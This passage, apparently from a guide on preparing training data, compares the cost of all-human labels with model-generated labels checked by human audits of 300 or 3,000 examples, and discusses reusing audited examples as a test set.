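| Approach | At $1.30 per human label | At $18.50 per human label |
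|---|---|---|
| All human labels | $13,000 | $185,000 |
| All generated labels | $100 | $100 |
| Generated labels, 300 audited | $490 | $5,650 |
| Generated labels, 3,000 audited | $4,000 | $55,600 |

Auditing 300 labels costs a small fraction of what an all-human dataset would, even if difficult tasks raise the price of a generated label to $0.10. If the audit reveals a systematic mistake, the developer can change the prompt, regenerate the labels for $100 and pay for another audit. The audited examples can also serve as a test set for the trained model if the developer keeps them out of training.

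Checking for rare faults takes much more work, and an all-human dataset may contain them too. Its labels also need an audit, especially on tasks that people do badly, such as the one with the pairs of blog posts.
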